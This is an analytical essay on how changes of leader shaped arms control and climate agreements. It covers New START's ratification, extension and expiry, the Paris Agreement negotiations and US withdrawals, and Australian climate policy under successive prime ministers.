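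Bombers were an exception. Each counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Either side could therefore have several hundred more weapons available than the official total. The usual justification is that bombers are slow, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack, and that neither country kept them loaded.

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The other eight were for weapons and sites out of service. Every missile had its own identification number, and the two governments exchanged full data twice a year and told each other when missiles moved. American inspectors did not return to Votkinsk, because Russia had refused to renew their access when it no longer had equivalent access in the United States.

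The reductions were small. A limit of 1,550 sounds like a cut of 30 percent from the top of the 2002 range, but part of the difference came from counting bombers as one. The official figures for February 2011, when the treaty came into force, and February 2018, when the limits took effect, were:

| | Limit | US, 2011 | Russia, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
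| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 652 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 779 |

Russia already met two of the treaty's three limits when it took effect. Its Soviet-built missiles were wearing out faster than its factories could replace them, so its numbers would have stayed low for years even without a treaty. The United States had more to remove, but much of that was empty silos and bombers it no longer used for nuclear missions. The treaty did more to let each side see what the other had than to reduce either arsenal. It did not limit short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more, or warheads in storage.

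### The price of ratification

When Obama signed the treaty, his party held 59 of the 100 Senate seats, eight short of the two thirds needed to approve it. In December 2009, before there was a text, all 40 Republicans and one independent had written to him that they would not support further reductions without a programme to modernise the American arsenal. Together, these 41 senators had more than enough votes to block any treaty.

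Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican, led the bargaining. He had helped defeat the CTBT in 1999, when the Senate rejected it 51 to 48. Kyl argued that the laboratories and factories that maintained American warheads were falling apart. This was partly true, as some of the buildings dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

In May 2010 the administration sent the Senate a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on the weapons laboratories and factories and more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. This was a side payment, a concession on another matter to win support for an agreement. Richard Lugar of Indiana, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the treaty from the start. Two other Republicans, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia, joined him in September, and the committee approved the treaty by 14 to 4, as Woolf records.

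The Republicans then gained six Senate seats in the November elections. Obama would need at least 14 Republican votes in the new Senate, which would meet in January, compared with 9 in the old one. His officials flew to Arizona to brief Kyl and raised the offer for laboratories and factories to about $85 billion. On 16 November Kyl said there was not enough time left to deal with the treaty that year. Obama decided to go ahead without him.

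Kissinger, Shultz and three other former Republican secretaries of state helped Obama by publishing an article in favour of ratification, which most military leaders also supported when asked. Opponents focused mostly on missile defence. The treaty's preamble recognised a connection between offensive and defensive weapons, and one of its articles forbade converting missile silos to hold interceptors. John McCain, whom Obama had beaten in 2008, proposed deleting the preamble's reference to that connection. Any change to the text would have meant negotiating with Russia again, and the Senate rejected his amendment by 59 to 37.

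On 20 December Obama wrote to four senators who dealt with the budget, promising to request the money for a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, the third-ranking Republican, announced the next day that he would vote for the treaty. He said it left the country with enough warheads to blow any attacker "to kingdom come". The Senate held more than 20 hearings on the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), and approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour, and Kyl and McCain voted against. The Senate had approved the INF Treaty, which required much more of both countries, with only five votes against.

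It is hard to say how much of the money Obama would have spent anyway. His budget of February 2010, two months before the signing, had already raised spending on the weapons laboratories and factories by about a tenth, and any president would have had to replace the ageing missile submarines at some point. But the bargain made the spending difficult to cut. When Obama postponed the planned laboratory at Los Alamos in 2012, Republicans accused him of breaking his word. By 2017 the Congressional Budget Office expected nuclear forces to cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years. A president with a more hawkish reputation might have got the same treaty through the Senate with a smaller spending commitment.

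### What remained of the Prague agenda

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) was the obvious next step, but Obama never asked the Senate to vote on it. To get New START ratified, he had already promised sceptical Republicans the new laboratories and warhead work that he could have offered them in return for a permanent end to testing. New START had also taken up most of a year, during which the Democrats lost six Senate seats. Twenty-six senators had opposed it even though it barely reduced the arsenal, so a total ban on tests had little chance in the more Republican Senate that followed. American ratification wouldn't have brought the CTBT into force unless several other countries, including China, India and Pakistan, also ratified it. Russia, which had ratified it in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

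Negotiations on the treaty on uranium and plutonium production never began. The Geneva conference that was supposed to draft it works by consensus, and Pakistan, which was still building up its stocks, blocked the talks. In Berlin in June 2013, Obama offered to reduce deployed long-range warheads by up to a third if Russia did the same, but Russia was not interested. The two countries never began talks on short-range weapons, although the Senate had told Obama to seek such talks. North Korea carried out four nuclear tests while he was president.

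Obama did better where he did not need a treaty. Four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016 persuaded several countries to give up or lock away weapons-grade uranium, though not all of it within four years. The 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme was also part of this agenda and lasted until Trump left it in 2018. Ratification was not the only obstacle to the rest of the agenda. Even if New START had required no concessions, Obama would still have faced Pakistan's veto and Putin's refusal.

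### The deadline, Medvedev and Putin

The expiry of START I would have put pressure on any president elected in 2008. Bush had already promised a binding successor, and the armed forces wanted to keep the inspections. During the campaign, McCain had called for a new agreement with Russia and for verification based on START I. But the deadline did not force the two countries to sign a new treaty. They could have extended START I, though neither government wanted to. When it lapsed, they went fourteen months without inspections, and no crisis followed.

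McCain as president would probably have taken longer to reach a treaty with Russia. He had been much harsher than Obama over the war in Georgia, and he supported the plan to put missile interceptors in Poland. Moscow might have refused a treaty while that plan stood, or accepted only a simple one that kept some of the inspections. McCain would have had an easier time getting a treaty through the Senate. He voted against New START in 2010, but he was in opposition by then, so the vote does not prove that he would have refused to sign a similar treaty as president. Obama's election therefore seems to have affected how soon the treaty came, and perhaps how thorough it was, more than whether there would be one.

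Russia's change of leader was mostly nominal. Medvedev owed his position to Putin and depended on the same supporting coalition, and few people think he could have signed an arms treaty that Putin opposed. In December 2009 Putin complained publicly that American missile defence was holding up the talks, but they succeeded a few months later. Putin had good reason to approve the treaty, because it limited American forces while requiring almost no change to Russia's. He kept to it after he returned to the presidency in May 2012, and Russia met the limits on time in 2018, four years after seizing Crimea.

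Medvedev probably mattered more to the reset as a whole. Under him Russia let American troops and weapons cross its territory to Afghanistan, voted for new UN sanctions on Iran and cancelled a sale of air defence missiles to Tehran. In March 2011 Russia abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. Putin compared the resolution to a call for a crusade, and Medvedev publicly rebuked him, which suggests that he had made the decision himself. NATO's bombing then helped bring down the Libyan government, and Putin seems to have concluded that the abstention was a mistake.

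The reset soon ended after Putin's return. He had blamed the US State Department for the protests against him in the winter of 2011–12. In 2012 Russia expelled the American aid agency, and Congress imposed sanctions on Russian officials over the death in prison of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had exposed corruption. In 2013 Russia gave asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets, and Obama cancelled a summit in Moscow. Some of these quarrels would have come up under Medvedev too. But Obama had little chance of another arms agreement once Putin saw American policy as a threat to his own rule.

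### The extension of 2021

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but it could be extended once, for up to five years, without another vote in the US Senate. Putin had offered to extend it. Trump, in his first term, wanted a three-way agreement that included China, but China refused. In October 2020 his officials offered a one-year extension if the United States and Russia also froze their total number of warheads, including short-range ones. Moscow accepted a freeze in principle but not the verification Washington wanted, and the two sides had no deal when Trump left office.

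Biden became president on 20 January 2021. In a telephone call on 26 January, he and Putin agreed to extend New START for the full five years. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

The extension of New START is about as clear an effect of leader turnover as any in the history of arms control. Putin, the treaty, the two arsenals and the deadline were the same in January as in December, and only the American president had changed. The selection problem doesn't arise either, since hardly any Americans chose between Trump and Biden because of New START. Trump might still have extended the treaty at the last minute if he had won, since his officials may have been holding out for better terms and had less reason to hurry before the deadline. But Biden only had to accept an existing offer, which required no new limits, inspections or side payment.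 A new leader can do that in two weeks, whereas negotiating a new treaty had taken Obama more than a year.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and, as PBS reports, never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that he could not let Americans inspect nuclear bases while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat. He did not withdraw, and he promised to keep to the numerical limits. In response, Washington stopped sending its own data. The limits remained, but without verification, which had been the more valuable part of the treaty.

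New START could not be extended a second time. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe its central limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump, by then in his second term, called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reports that Trump called it "badly negotiated" the same day and said experts should work on a better one. His officials wanted the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to deal with China's growing arsenal.

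Biden extended the treaty in 2021 and it lapsed under Trump, but conditions had changed too much to attribute the difference to the president alone. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key factors that obstructed an extension. China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Some Democrats as well as Republicans had begun to argue that the United States might need more weapons to deter two large rivals at once. A different president could hardly have got a new treaty with inspections in 2025. But a president like Biden might well have accepted Putin's informal offer, which would have required little of the United States and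 allowed more time.

The treaty's expiry did not immediately set off an arms race. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Both countries can exceed them fairly quickly by putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. Liang reports that Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could do this faster than the United States.

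### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, has four points. The last repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva statement on nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits on nuclear weapons and no date for talks.

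Xi did leave out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This may be a small opening, or only politeness from the host. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the next day that as far as he understood, China's position had not changed, and that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether between two countries or three (Interfax, *Ryabkov Sees No Grounds for an Early Resumption of Dialogue on Nuclear Arms*).

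Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to give notice of missile launches. Russia already has separate agreements of this kind with the United States and China.

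The same analysis proposes, as a longer-term aim, that all three countries voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could accept the limit without giving anything up, much as Russia did in 2010. A week after the summit, Putin's foreign policy aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to Bashinform's *Ushakov* (2026).

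## Obama's second term and the Paris Agreement

Barack Obama signed New START in his second year as president. In his seventh, on 12 December 2015, 196 parties adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change. His arrival in office therefore can't by itself explain the agreement. He had also tried for a climate agreement in his first year, with a much friendlier Congress, and had mostly failed.

Climate agreements are harder to make than arms treaties in one respect, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a country could spend 10 billion dollars on reducing its emissions, and that this would prevent 30 billion dollars of damage worldwide, including 3 billion at home. The world as a whole would gain 20 billion dollars, but the country would lose 7 billion unless its cut persuaded others to cut too, so almost every government would like the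 others to go first.

### Kyoto and the Senate

Later UN climate agreements all rest on the Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that George H. W. Bush signed and the Senate approved in 1992. Under it, rich countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) explains that the negotiators deliberately worded this as an aim, not a legal duty. In Berlin in 1995, the parties decided to negotiate stronger commitments, but only for rich countries.

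The US Senate objected before the negotiators had finished. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, proposed a resolution on what the United States should refuse to sign. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting new, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but it was a clear warning that the Senate would reject such a treaty. John Kerry, who would lead the American delegation in Paris as secretary of state, voted for it.

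Less than five months later, the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which failed the first condition because it set binding numerical limits on emissions for rich countries but none for China or India. The administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, two months after taking office, and many foreign governments blamed him for the deadlock that followed. If Al Gore had won in 2000, he would probably have gone on negotiating, as he had gone to Kyoto himself to rescue the talks, but it is hard to see how he would have won the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify the protocol. It came into force without the United States in 2005. According to Bodansky, the countries with targets then produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

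### Copenhagen and the failed Senate bill

In the 2008 election both Obama and McCain promised to limit American emissions through cap and trade, in which the government sets a falling limit on total emissions and companies trade permits to emit within it. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate had not acted when Obama flew to Copenhagen in December for a conference that many hoped would produce a successor to Kyoto. He could offer only a provisional cut of about 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020.

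On the last day of the Copenhagen conference, Obama worked out a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. A handful of other countries refused to adopt it. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, recalls that Venezuela's delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged her hand until it bled to make her objection heard. The conference only "took note" of the accord, which had no legal force. However, the accord let countries set their own targets, a method the parties formally adopted at Cancún in 2010 and later used in the Paris Agreement.

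Democratic leaders gave up on the Senate climate bill in July 2010 without a vote. They held 59 seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, several Democrats from coal and industrial states opposed the bill, and the main Republican working on it had dropped out. Republicans won the House that November, which ended any chance of a climate law while Obama was president.

Obama's experience suggests that a new leader is not enough to open the way to a climate agreement. He wanted one in his first two years in office, when his party controlled both houses of Congress and foreign governments were glad to see Bush go, but he succeeded only in 2015, when his opponents controlled both houses.

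### What changed after 2012

Obama tried to reduce emissions without Congress. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act, a law from 1970, covered greenhouse gases. In June 2013 Obama announced that he would use it to limit emissions from power plants. A year later his officials proposed the Clean Power Plan, which according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* would reduce those plants' emissions by 30 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Other governments could now see how he might keep a promise to cut emissions without Congress's help. But the Supreme Court blocked the plan two months after the Paris conference, and it never took effect.

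Cheap natural gas helped more than the plan did. New drilling methods had lowered the price of gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2005 to a third in 2015. Solar panels also became about 80 percent cheaper between 2009 and 2015, largely because Chinese factories made so many. Obama had put more than $80 billion into clean energy during the recession of 2009, but cheap gas and most of the fall in solar panel prices would have come under any president.

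In January 2013 the smog in Beijing exceeded the top of the scale on the American embassy's air monitor. That September the Chinese government set limits on coal in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. China's coal use had more than doubled in ten years, but its growth slowed, and official figures showed a fall in 2014. Burning less coal reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, so China's leaders could offer other countries limits on carbon emissions while meeting their own city-dwellers' demands for cleaner air.

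China also had a new leader, Xi Jinping, who took over the Communist Party in November 2012 and the presidency the following March. Under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, China had resisted outside checks on its emissions and any limit on their total. In June 2013 Xi and Obama met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners.

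Xi's influence is hard to separate from that of the smog, because he came to power within weeks of its arrival. The most plausible alternative leader was Li Keqiang. Many observers had once expected him to get the top job, but he became prime minister instead. Li declared a "war on pollution" in March 2014. As leader, he would probably have offered the Americans something similar to what Xi did, though perhaps later or with less ceremony.

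### The announcement in Beijing

On 12 November 2014, eight days after the Republicans won the Senate, Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing. The Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) prints the full text. The United States intended to reduce its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and would try to reach the peak earlier. It also intended to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called the pact an "unrealistic plan".

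The White House calculated that the United States would have to double the pace of its reductions, from 1.2 percent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 percent. China would need to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other clean power, more than the capacity of all its coal plants at the time. China had never before agreed that its emissions would stop rising.

The Chinese target was less demanding than it sounded. The White House expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of the country's economic reforms and plans to clean up its air. By 2024 China was getting almost 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources, six years ahead of schedule, although its emissions had kept rising for most of the decade. The United States missed its own target, with emissions in 2025 only about a fifth below the 2005 level.

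The announcement had more effect on other governments. The two countries produced over a third of the world's emissions and had been on opposite sides of the division between rich and developing countries that the Senate objected to in 1997. After they announced targets together, other large developing countries found it harder to argue that targets were only for the rich. The text also added "in light of different national circumstances" to the convention's formula that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". A country's obligations could now depend on its present situation as well as on which list it had been on in 1992. The Paris Agreement includes almost the same phrase.

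### An agreement that the Senate would not see

The Paris negotiations had begun at Durban in 2011, after the parties agreed on a mandate for an outcome "with legal force" that would apply to everyone. Bodansky points out that nobody knew what this phrase meant. The European Union could take it to mean a treaty, and India something less.

At Warsaw in 2013 the parties invited all countries to prepare "nationally determined contributions", targets that each country would choose for itself. In a publication by the London research institute IIED (2021), one of the talks' two co-chairs recalls that some countries thought chairs should not propose texts of their own. He believes nationally determined contributions would not have become a reality if he and his co-chair had been less bold. Chairs may overrate their own importance, as national leaders do, and he concedes that the decision belonged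 to the parties. But Obama and Xi were clearly not the only individuals who mattered.

Self-set targets suited Obama, who needed an agreement he could join without Congress. According to Just Security, a legal website, he had neither a two-thirds majority in the Senate nor a simple majority in both houses for a climate agreement. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister of France, which was hosting the conference, said in 2015 that "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, later used this remark against the agreement.

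Under international law the Paris Agreement is a treaty, but many of its provisions are not legal duties. The verb usually decides. "Shall" creates a duty, and "should" only makes a recommendation. The text in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* treats the main questions like this:

| What a country might do | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|
| Submit a target every five years | Yes |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target | Yes |
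| Meet the target | No |
| Report its emissions and its progress | Yes |
| Let experts review the reports | Yes |
| If it is a rich country, choose a target that cuts emissions across its whole economy | No |

Suppose Arvia promises to cut its emissions by 20 percent, passes laws to achieve this, and manages only 5 percent. It must report the failure, and other countries can question it in public, but it has broken no legal duty. A committee of experts can look into cases where a country neglects its legal duties, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties compare their combined efforts with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Each country's new target is supposed to go further than its last.

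Obama could accept such a deal as an executive agreement because the Senate had already approved most of its binding duties. NRDC's *Can Congress Stop the Climate Change Deal?* notes that the 1992 convention already required countries to plan reductions and report their emissions. The targets also created no new legal duty, and his officials thought that existing laws, above all the Clean Air Act, allowed them to do what was needed at home.

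The Heritage Foundation disagreed, arguing that in 1992 the executive branch had promised to bring any later "targets and timetables" back to the Senate. The administration answered that the promise covered only binding targets. On that reading, Paris did not breach the 1997 resolution either, since it imposed no binding limits on any country. This fit the resolution's wording, but the senators had wanted China to take on firm commitments as well, and had probably not pictured an agreement in which no country did.

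### "Shall" and "should"

The agreement nearly failed on the last afternoon of the talks. When the French hosts handed out the final text on 12 December, American lawyers found that Article 4.4 said rich countries "shall" take the lead with cuts across their whole economies. Earlier drafts had said "should", and the next sentence still used "should" for developing countries. Kerry remembered saying, "We cannot do this, and we will not do this." In Friedman's account, the Americans feared that the new wording would make the cuts legally binding and send the agreement to a Republican Senate. The change would also have restored the old division between rich and poor countries.

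Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, insisted that it was a clerical error. But some delegates suspected a special favour for the United States, and others might raise complaints of their own if the French reopened the text. Nicaragua disliked the whole agreement. The New Daily (2015), an Australian news site, reports that Obama and Raúl Castro, the president of Cuba, telephoned the Nicaraguans, and that China lobbied other countries to allow the correction. Meanwhile, Kerry talked to the Chinese negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, on the floor.

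Shortly after seven in the evening, Fabius had a clerk read out a list of typographical errors, including the change from "shall" to "should". At 7.26 he declared the agreement adopted. Gurdial Singh Nijar, a Malaysian who spoke for a group of developing countries including India, complained that "shall" had been one of his group's firmest demands and that "the U.S. gets what it wants".

### Obama, the French and everyone else

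Obama was president during both the Copenhagen and Paris conferences, so a change of American leader can't be the reason that one failed and the other succeeded. Most of the credit must go to changed conditions and to letting each country set its own target. Under Kyoto, negotiators had to agree on each rich country's target, and any country that disliked its own could hold up the rest, whereas the Paris method let a reluctant government promise little. By the last day in Paris, 187 countries had submitted targets, including Venezuela, whose delegate was again Salerno.

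This made the agreement less ambitious. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, cites an estimate that the targets would lead to warming of 2.4 to 2.7°C even if every country met them. Streck, Keenlyside and Unger (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, worried that the agreement might remain "a shell" unless countries took enough action and provided enough money.

The Senate was only one reason the targets were not binding. The European Union wanted a text that would let it call them binding, but Bodansky writes that many states strongly opposed any obligation to achieve them. China and India would very probably have rejected one whatever the Senate thought. American politics explains the agreement's exact wording better than its general design. It may also have spared other reluctant governments from having to object themselves.

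French diplomacy also made a difference. National leaders had arrived at the end of the Copenhagen conference, when almost nothing was ready for them to approve. For Paris, the French invited leaders to the opening day and left the bargaining to ministers and officials. French leaders had also visited more than 140 countries beforehand. On the final afternoon, Fabius had enough goodwill among the delegates to treat a disputed word as a typing mistake, which the Danish hosts of 2009 probably could not have done.

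Obama contributed the agreement with Xi and a set of American policies that other governments could find credible, at least for a while. If Mitt Romney had won in 2012, the Beijing announcement would almost certainly not have happened, because Romney wanted to stop the government from using the Clean Air Act to regulate carbon dioxide. Obama won by about four percentage points, so imagining a Romney victory requires a larger change to history than imagining a Humphrey victory in 1968. France would still have hosted the conference, gas would still have been cheap and Beijing would still have had smog, so countries would probably still have reached some agreement in which they set their own targets. But China and India could have promised less and pointed to Washington as the reason, and countries might have joined much more slowly.

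The United States and China formally joined the Paris Agreement together in China on 3 September 2016. Obama had signed the American acceptance on 29 August, according to the Congressional Research Service. To take effect, the agreement needed at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions. It came into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years. Donald Trump, who had promised to withdraw the United States from the agreement, won the presidential election on 8 November.

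### Leaving, rejoining and leaving again

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. But no party could give notice until it had been in the agreement for three years, and notice took another year to take effect. World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* explains that the United States told the UN in August 2017 that it would leave as soon as it was allowed to. Because the agreement had come into force so quickly, these rules kept the United States in it for almost all of Trump's first term, though he immediately dropped Obama's target and stopped American payments to the UN's main climate fund.

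The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden reversed it on his first day in office with a single sentence, published in the White House's *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America* (2021). The United States became a party again thirty days later, after an absence of 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The three-year minimum had passed by then, since the United States had rejoined in February 2021, according to a treaty notice in the database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

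On 7 January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies and treaties. WRI's *Statement* (2026) notes that they included the 1992 climate convention and the UN's panel of climate scientists. No country had left the convention before.

| Step | President | Notice or acceptance | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the Paris Agreement | Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
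| Leaves | Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoins | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Leaves again | Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Leaves the climate convention | Trump | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The last two lines are based on two notices that the United Nations sent to governments, both titled *United States of America* (2025 and 2026). The United States remains a party to the convention until late February 2027, but it no longer sends anyone to the meetings.

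These reversals are the obvious drawback of avoiding the Senate, but Senate approval would not have prevented an exit, as the ends of the ABM and INF treaties show. The Senate had also approved the climate convention. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty* (2026) argues that a president acting alone can't lawfully leave such a treaty, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

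Approval by two thirds of the Senate shows that an agreement has support in both parties, and that support may protect it better than the law does. The United States stayed in the convention through George W. Bush's eight years in office and Trump's first term. The Paris Agreement never had much Republican support, and Obama could not have gained it by submitting the text to a Senate that would have rejected it. He had to choose between an agreement that a successor might leave and no American participation.

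Another weakness of the agreement is that countries set their own targets. In the abstract of his 2016 article, Bodansky writes that the agreement "reflects rather than drives national policy". When an election changes a country's policy, as elections also did in Australia and Brazil, the agreement does little to preserve the old policy. Even if the United States had stayed in under Trump, it could have submitted a weak target or ignored its existing one.

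Leaving the convention may be harder to undo. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still count. If it did, rejoining both treaties would take about four months, the sum of their waiting periods. Otherwise, the president would need 67 votes in the Senate, which no climate treaty could get today.

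### What other countries did

No other country left the Paris Agreement after Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw. At a summit in Hamburg that July, the other 19 members of the G20 group of large economies called the agreement irreversible. Nicaragua, which had objected strongly in Paris, joined in October, and Syria followed in November.

When the first exit took effect in 2020, Jordans and Borenstein (2020) reported for the Associated Press that it had no immediate impact on international efforts. Chile, France, Italy and Britain issued a statement of regret together with the UN's climate agency. Six weeks earlier, Xi had promised that China would become carbon neutral, absorbing as much carbon dioxide as it emits, before 2060. Japan and South Korea had promised the same by 2050. With the American election close, some of these governments may have been expecting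 Biden to win, but they acted before the result was known.

The second US withdrawal has not led many other countries to leave either. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina has stayed in under Javier Milei, an ally of Trump. In September 2025 China set its first target for an actual reduction in emissions, 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, which many analysts thought too low. Sadasivam (2025), in *2025*, describes the rest of the world, led by China, as racing to build renewable energy while the United States isolated itself. But most countries missed that year's deadline for new targets, and the annual climate conference in Brazil ended without a plan to give up fossil fuels.

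Staying in the agreement does not prove much, because it requires so little. Canada left Kyoto in 2011, when it was far above its emissions limit and would otherwise have had to buy credits from other countries to make up the difference. A country that misses its Paris target owes nothing, so it has no such reason to leave. These governments also joined while the United States was taking part, so the fact that they have stayed does not show that they would have made the agreement without the United States.

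In June 2026 China, the European Union and Canada hosted a meeting of ministers in Brussels to prepare for that year's conference. InfoQuest, a Thai news agency, reported that China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said the process would not stop or slow down because some countries stayed away. But with the United States absent, poorer countries have lost American money for coping with climate change. According to the Brussels Times, the research group Climate Action Tracker estimates that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C to the 2.6°C of global warming already expected under existing policies.

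COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, a week after the Democrats had won control of Congress. Trump again sent no delegation, but 18 members of the House went on their own, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Yaw Bediako Osafo, a Ghanaian negotiator, recalled in Gelles and Friedman's *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (2026) that everyone used to listen whenever the Americans had the microphone. Kerry thought other countries would welcome the United States back under a Democratic president after 2028, provided "there's no arrogance and there's a readiness to work".

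## Australia and Brazil, where climate policy changed with elections

Australia and Brazil both joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 and have stayed in it, but their domestic climate policies have changed direction several times. Australia changed its prime minister seven times between 2007 and 2022. In Brazil, forest clearing in the Amazon fell, rose and fell again within about twenty years. The effects of leaders are easier to check here than in arms control, because both countries publish figures every year.

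### From Howard to Albanese

John Howard led the Coalition, an alliance of the conservative Liberal and National parties, and was prime minister from 1996 to 2007. Most rich countries accepted cuts from 1990 levels at Kyoto in 1997, but Howard's government won the right to increase Australia's emissions by 8 percent. Australia could also include emissions from land clearing in its 1990 total. The Point's *Australia's emissions have fallen 1.6% in the last year* notes that Australia cleared a lot of land in 1990, so it could make up for other emissions by clearing less. Howard still refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

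By 2007 Australia was in a long drought, and even Howard had promised a system of tradable emissions permits. Kevin Rudd's Labor Party won the election that November, and on 3 December, his first day in office, Rudd signed the document ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Ratification required little of Rudd, because an Australian government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament and the country was already close to meeting its target, but Howard would almost certainly not have done it.

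Rudd needed the Senate to pass his cap-and-trade bill, which would limit emissions at home. Malcolm Turnbull, the opposition leader, had agreed to support it, but on 1 December 2009 the Liberals voted by 42 to 41 to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the bill. The Senate rejected it the next day. If one Liberal had voted the other way, Australia would probably have had a carbon market from 2011, with the support of both main parties. The Greens could also have saved the bill, but they voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

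Rudd shelved the plan in April 2010, and his party replaced him with Julia Gillard in June. She promised voters she would not introduce a carbon tax. But the August election left her without a majority, and she needed the support of the Greens, who wanted a price on carbon. From July 2012 several hundred large polluters had to pay 23 Australian dollars for each tonne they emitted. The coalition Gillard depended on explains the carbon price better than her own preferences do, since she had promised the opposite.

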